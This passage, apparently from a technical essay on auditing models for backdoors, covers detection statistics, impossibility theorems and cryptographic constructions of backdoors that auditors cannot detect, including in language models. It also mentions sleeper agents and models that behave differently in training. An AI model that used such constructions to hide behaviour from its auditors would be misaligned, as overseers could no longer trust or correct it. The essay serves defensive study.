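It is hard to build a single test that uses little enough compute to run on 10,000 models and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Reese and colleagues suggest combining less accurate defences that need little compute with more accurate ones that need more. An auditor can screen every model with a loose threshold, then apply a strict test to fresh data from the flagged models, as in the two-stage search for trigger tokens. A model counts as suspicious only if it fails both tests.

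Suppose the screening test detects 95% of backdoored models with a false-positive rate of 10%, and the follow-up test detects 93% with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

detection rate = 0.95 × 0.93 = 88%
false-positive rate = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

| | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by screening | 9.5 | 999 |
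| Flagged by both tests | 8.8 | 10 |

The auditor runs the expensive follow-up test on about 1,000 models instead of 10,000, and about half of the final alarms are real. The screening threshold has to be loose because the follow-up test cannot catch a backdoored model that has already passed the screen.

Multiplying the two rates gives too low a figure if the same clean models tend to fail both tests. This can happen when the tests share data. If the follow-up only applies a stricter threshold to the same scores, every model that fails it has also failed the screening, so the combined false-positive rate is 1%, not 0.1%, and the repository produces 100 false alarms. Fresh answers remove the overlap that is due to chance, but they don't help if a clean model has a lasting peculiarity that both tests react to, such as one of the accidental shortcuts that Reese and colleagues describe. A follow-up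 is more likely to be independent if it measures something different from the screening. CLIBE's screening altered the model's weights, for example, while its follow-up measured the model's mistakes on new texts.

Dependence between the tests affects the detection rate much less than the false-positive rate. In this example, the combined detection rate is between 88% and 93% however the tests are related, while the combined false-positive rate can be anything up to 1%.

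An auditor can measure the combined false-positive rate by putting clean models through both stages. Suppose the screening is known to flag 10% of clean models. To show that at most 1% of these fail the follow-up, the auditor needs 299 flagged clean models that all pass, and finding them takes about 2,990 clean models. A single test would need almost the same number to demonstrate a rate of 0.1%, but here only 299 go through the expensive follow-up. If the auditor assumes that the two stages produce false positives independently, any 299 clean models are enough to test the follow-up, and 29 without an alarm are enough to show that the screening flags at most 10%, but the 0.1% figure then depends on that assumption.

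## What can no threshold achieve?

Several theorems limit how well any detector, whatever its statistic and threshold, can do against every backdoor of some broad kind. Their conclusions differ a lot, mainly because they make different assumptions about who builds the model's weights and what the auditor can see.

### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues start with a coin toss. A developer collects N training examples. If the coin lands heads, an attacker replaces each example, with probability γ, by a draw from a backdoor distribution P_b. If it lands tails, every example comes from the clean distribution P₀. Both are distributions of labelled training examples, not of a model's answers. The developer then trains the model in the standard way, so the attacker influences the weights only through the data. The detector must determine how the coin landed. Guessing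 gives an error of 50%.

| Detector | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | the trained model and some clean examples |
| Type 1 | the training data and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | the training data and the exact clean distribution P₀ |
| Type 3 | the training data, P₀ and the backdoor distribution P_b |

Each detector can do anything the ones above it can, since anyone with the training data could train the model. A limit on the detector in one row therefore applies to those in every row above it. An auditor who downloads a model from a public repository is in the top row.

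The bound given earlier for a rare trigger comes from this setting. Even a detector that knows P_b has an error of at least

½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. The product γN is the expected number of poisoned examples.

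This bound stops mattering once the attacker poisons more than a few examples. It is already zero at γN = 1 and TV = 1, and Microsoft's sleeper agents each had more than 1,000 poisoned examples. A detector designed with advance knowledge of the backdoor could easily find such attacks, but auditors don't have that knowledge.

### A detector for every backdoor

Suppose that a detector has to work for every pair of distributions whose TV is at least 1 − β, where β is small but not zero. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the data alphabet (the set of possible training examples) is infinite, no detector without knowledge of P_b can guarantee an error below 50%. This holds even if it has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. The proof builds a backdoor out of ordinary examples:

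1. Let clean examples take any of K values with equal probability.
2. Draw a secret list of M values at random, with M at most βK, and let P_b pick from this list. The list covers so few values that TV is at least 1 − β.
3. Show the detector N examples. If the attacker never picks the same place on the list twice, the poisoned examples are simply fresh random values, and the data look exactly like clean data.
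4. The only evidence is therefore a repeat, and repeats are rare when M is much larger than N².

Averaged over all possible lists, the detector's error is at least ½e^(−N²/(M − N)), so at least one list must produce an error this large. With N = 1,000 training examples and a list of M = 1 billion values, this lower bound is 49.95%. It approaches 50% as K and M grow without limit.

For a finite alphabet of K values, the same argument gives a minimum size for the training set. Keeping the error down to r requires

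N ≥ ½ ln(2r) + √( ¼(ln 2r)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2r)) ).

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels in 256 shades of grey, which allows about 10^1888 different images. With β = 0.001 and an error of 10%, the detector would need at least 10^942 training examples, while MNIST has 60,000.

I would not read much about practical detectors into that number, and the reason is in the proof.

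Under the definition, any P_b far enough from P₀ is a backdoor, whether or not a model trained on it would misbehave. The backdoor in the proof is a list of valid examples that appear too often. The alphabet also includes every pattern of random static as a possible clean image, although real digits make up only a tiny fraction of those patterns. The theorem rules out a guarantee against everything that fits the definition, but Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings. They conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker.

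They also give an example in which the poisoning does have an effect. Points in a plane belong to two classes, and the detector projects each point onto a fixed direction and tests whether the projections have the same distribution as in clean data. An attacker who knows the direction flips a point's label and moves the point so that this distribution stays the same. After the attacker had altered about half of 150 points, the classifier's decision boundary had moved, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24.

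A deviation threshold can detect backdoors when the alphabet is small. The detector raises an alarm when the TV between the observed shares and P₀ reaches γ(1 − β)/2. With ten categories, 10% poisoning and β = 0.001, about 30,000 examples are enough for a 5% error. An auditor can always sort the data into ten categories, but the guarantee then covers only backdoors that remain almost completely distinct from clean data after the sorting.

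### When the defender holds the triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker write the model directly, which is more power than poisoning gives. In return, the defender gets to see the input in question. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers yes or no.
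2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function f*, which differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share π of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · π) ),

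where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the class of allowed functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender can win by labelling a sample of ordinary inputs with the suspect function, training a new predictor on them, and running it on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictors give a different output from the suspect function. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and π is one in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs keep the error to roughly 1.5%.

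Here a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, whereas averaging over ordinary inputs makes it harder to catch. This is because the defender already has the triggered input, and a rarer backdoor is less likely to contaminate the samples used for relearning. But a class of networks with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the billions, and the formula then gives a guarantee only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

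The general strategy also takes exponential time, though a class of functions that can be learned quickly can also be defended quickly. For the class of all reasonably small circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that attackers can use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically.

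Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, and the defence rejects any input that ends at a very deep leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2^40. If the trigger ends at depth a in the original tree and b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs. So a + b is at least 40, and one of the two depths is at least 20. In the original tree, a random input gets that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or 0.1%. A threshold at depth 20 therefore keeps both error rates below 0.1%, and checking an input takes a single run of the tree.

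This all depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose it, they could arrange f and f* symmetrically, and nothing would show which was the original. Christiano and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for the case that motivated them, a model that learns during training to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. That trigger isn't chosen at random, and a defence that relearns the model might relearn the same behaviour.

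### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Without a suspicious input, the auditor has to judge the model itself. Honest training and the attacker's procedure each produce a distribution of models, and any test's detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two. If the TV is 1% and the auditor accepts 5% false positives, no threshold on any statistic detects more than 6% of the backdoored models. Cryptographic results usually prove something slightly weaker, that for any test with a feasible running time, the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most a negligible amount.

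*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. In one construction, a small change to the input carries a digital signature, and the model gives the attacker's answer whenever the signature is valid. Without the signing key, an auditor who can only send queries cannot feasibly find an input on which the model differs from the original, so the divergence is zero on every input the auditor tries.

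Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much testing by queries can miss, even without cryptography. Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in 10% of real requests, and always causes harm. After 100,000 random tests, any method of estimating the harm rate will have an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points for some model. Choosing queries adaptively does not help find triggers if a suitable random hash function decides which inputs they are, because each new query still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being one.

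Access to the weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction hides one in simple networks with one layer of random features. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but picks the "random" numbers with a hidden pattern. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for this construction, with no explicit trigger check for an auditor to find.

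*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers. The attacker adds a sparse pattern to the weights of the final layers and covers it with random noise. Telling the result from a copy with noise alone is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution in the relevant range. An auditor with the original weights could tell that somebody had changed them, but not whether the change was only noise. The attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points.

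*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers an auditor with unlimited computing power. Its networks begin with a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The attacker, who trains the network, generates the matrix together with a secret vector that it maps almost to zero, so adding this vector to any input hardly changes the output. Honest matrices have such vectors too, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker's advantage is knowing the vector, and the weights reveal almost nothing about whether the trainer knows one. This advantage is limited, because the attacker can find different inputs that give nearly the same output but can't choose that output. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the key to the earlier random-features backdoor gives little advantage, since outsiders can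 efficiently do better without it.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on obfuscation for its language-model backdoors, and requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) build transformer backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights.

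| Construction | What the attacker controls | Auditors who cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | the finished model | efficient, queries only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | the random numbers in training | efficient, with weights and training data |
| Choudhary and colleagues | the weights of a pretrained classifier | efficient, with all weights |
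| Bogdanov and colleagues | the random numbers in the first layer | any, with all weights |

### Backdoors trained in from data

None of the attackers in that table poisons data. Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier defences had found its statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026) proves this formally in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. So poisoning can install only rules that are feasible to learn, and a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct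 them.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One backdoor fired if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The other backdoor used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new sequences, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

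The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, though, not detecting a backdoor. A defender who has thousands of inputs labelled as triggers already knows that the backdoor exists. Kaneko also tried to obtain labels by running the PICCOLO trigger search on the backdoored model, given the attacker's output phrase. This worked well for backdoors that required one or two strings together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

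The reply also doesn't answer Pichler and colleagues' theorem, because their attacker only poisons data. Kaneko's result is compatible with the theorem because Kaneko's defender has examples of the trigger, while Pichler and colleagues' defender knows nothing about P_b. The better answer is that their worst case is artificial, but this is an argument about which backdoors are likely and doesn't prove that a detector will find them.

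Backdoors can leave traces in a model's weights, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* relies on these to detect them. But when the method's developer restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the trace is a by-product of the backdoor, not its mechanism. In general, an attacker who knows which statistic the auditor uses can train the model to keep that statistic low.

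How reassuring the reply is depends on where the model came from. A company that trained its own model on web data and worries that somebody poisoned the data is close to Kaneko's setting. Somebody who downloads finished weights is not, because the supplier could have edited them, and the edits may not be detectable from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer use random numbers supplied by the client and prove that the training was done correctly. This makes training considerably more expensive and works only if the client can specify the training algorithm.

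### What a threshold certifies

A threshold can guarantee an error rate for a stated null hypothesis and a stated class of alternatives. Suppose the baseline never produces a certain phrase, and an auditor raises an alarm if the phrase appears in any of 3,000 independent answers to prompts from a known source. This test has no false positives and, by the rule of three, has at least 95% power against any model that produces the phrase in at least 0.1% of its answers to prompts from that source.

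That class excludes backdoors that fire on one prompt in a million and backdoors that produce a different phrase. The auditor can enlarge the class with more prompts, more behaviours or access to the weights, and each addition needs its own error rate. But no threshold can rule out every hidden behaviour, because some of the models in the table above are almost as likely to pass the audit with the backdoor as without it.
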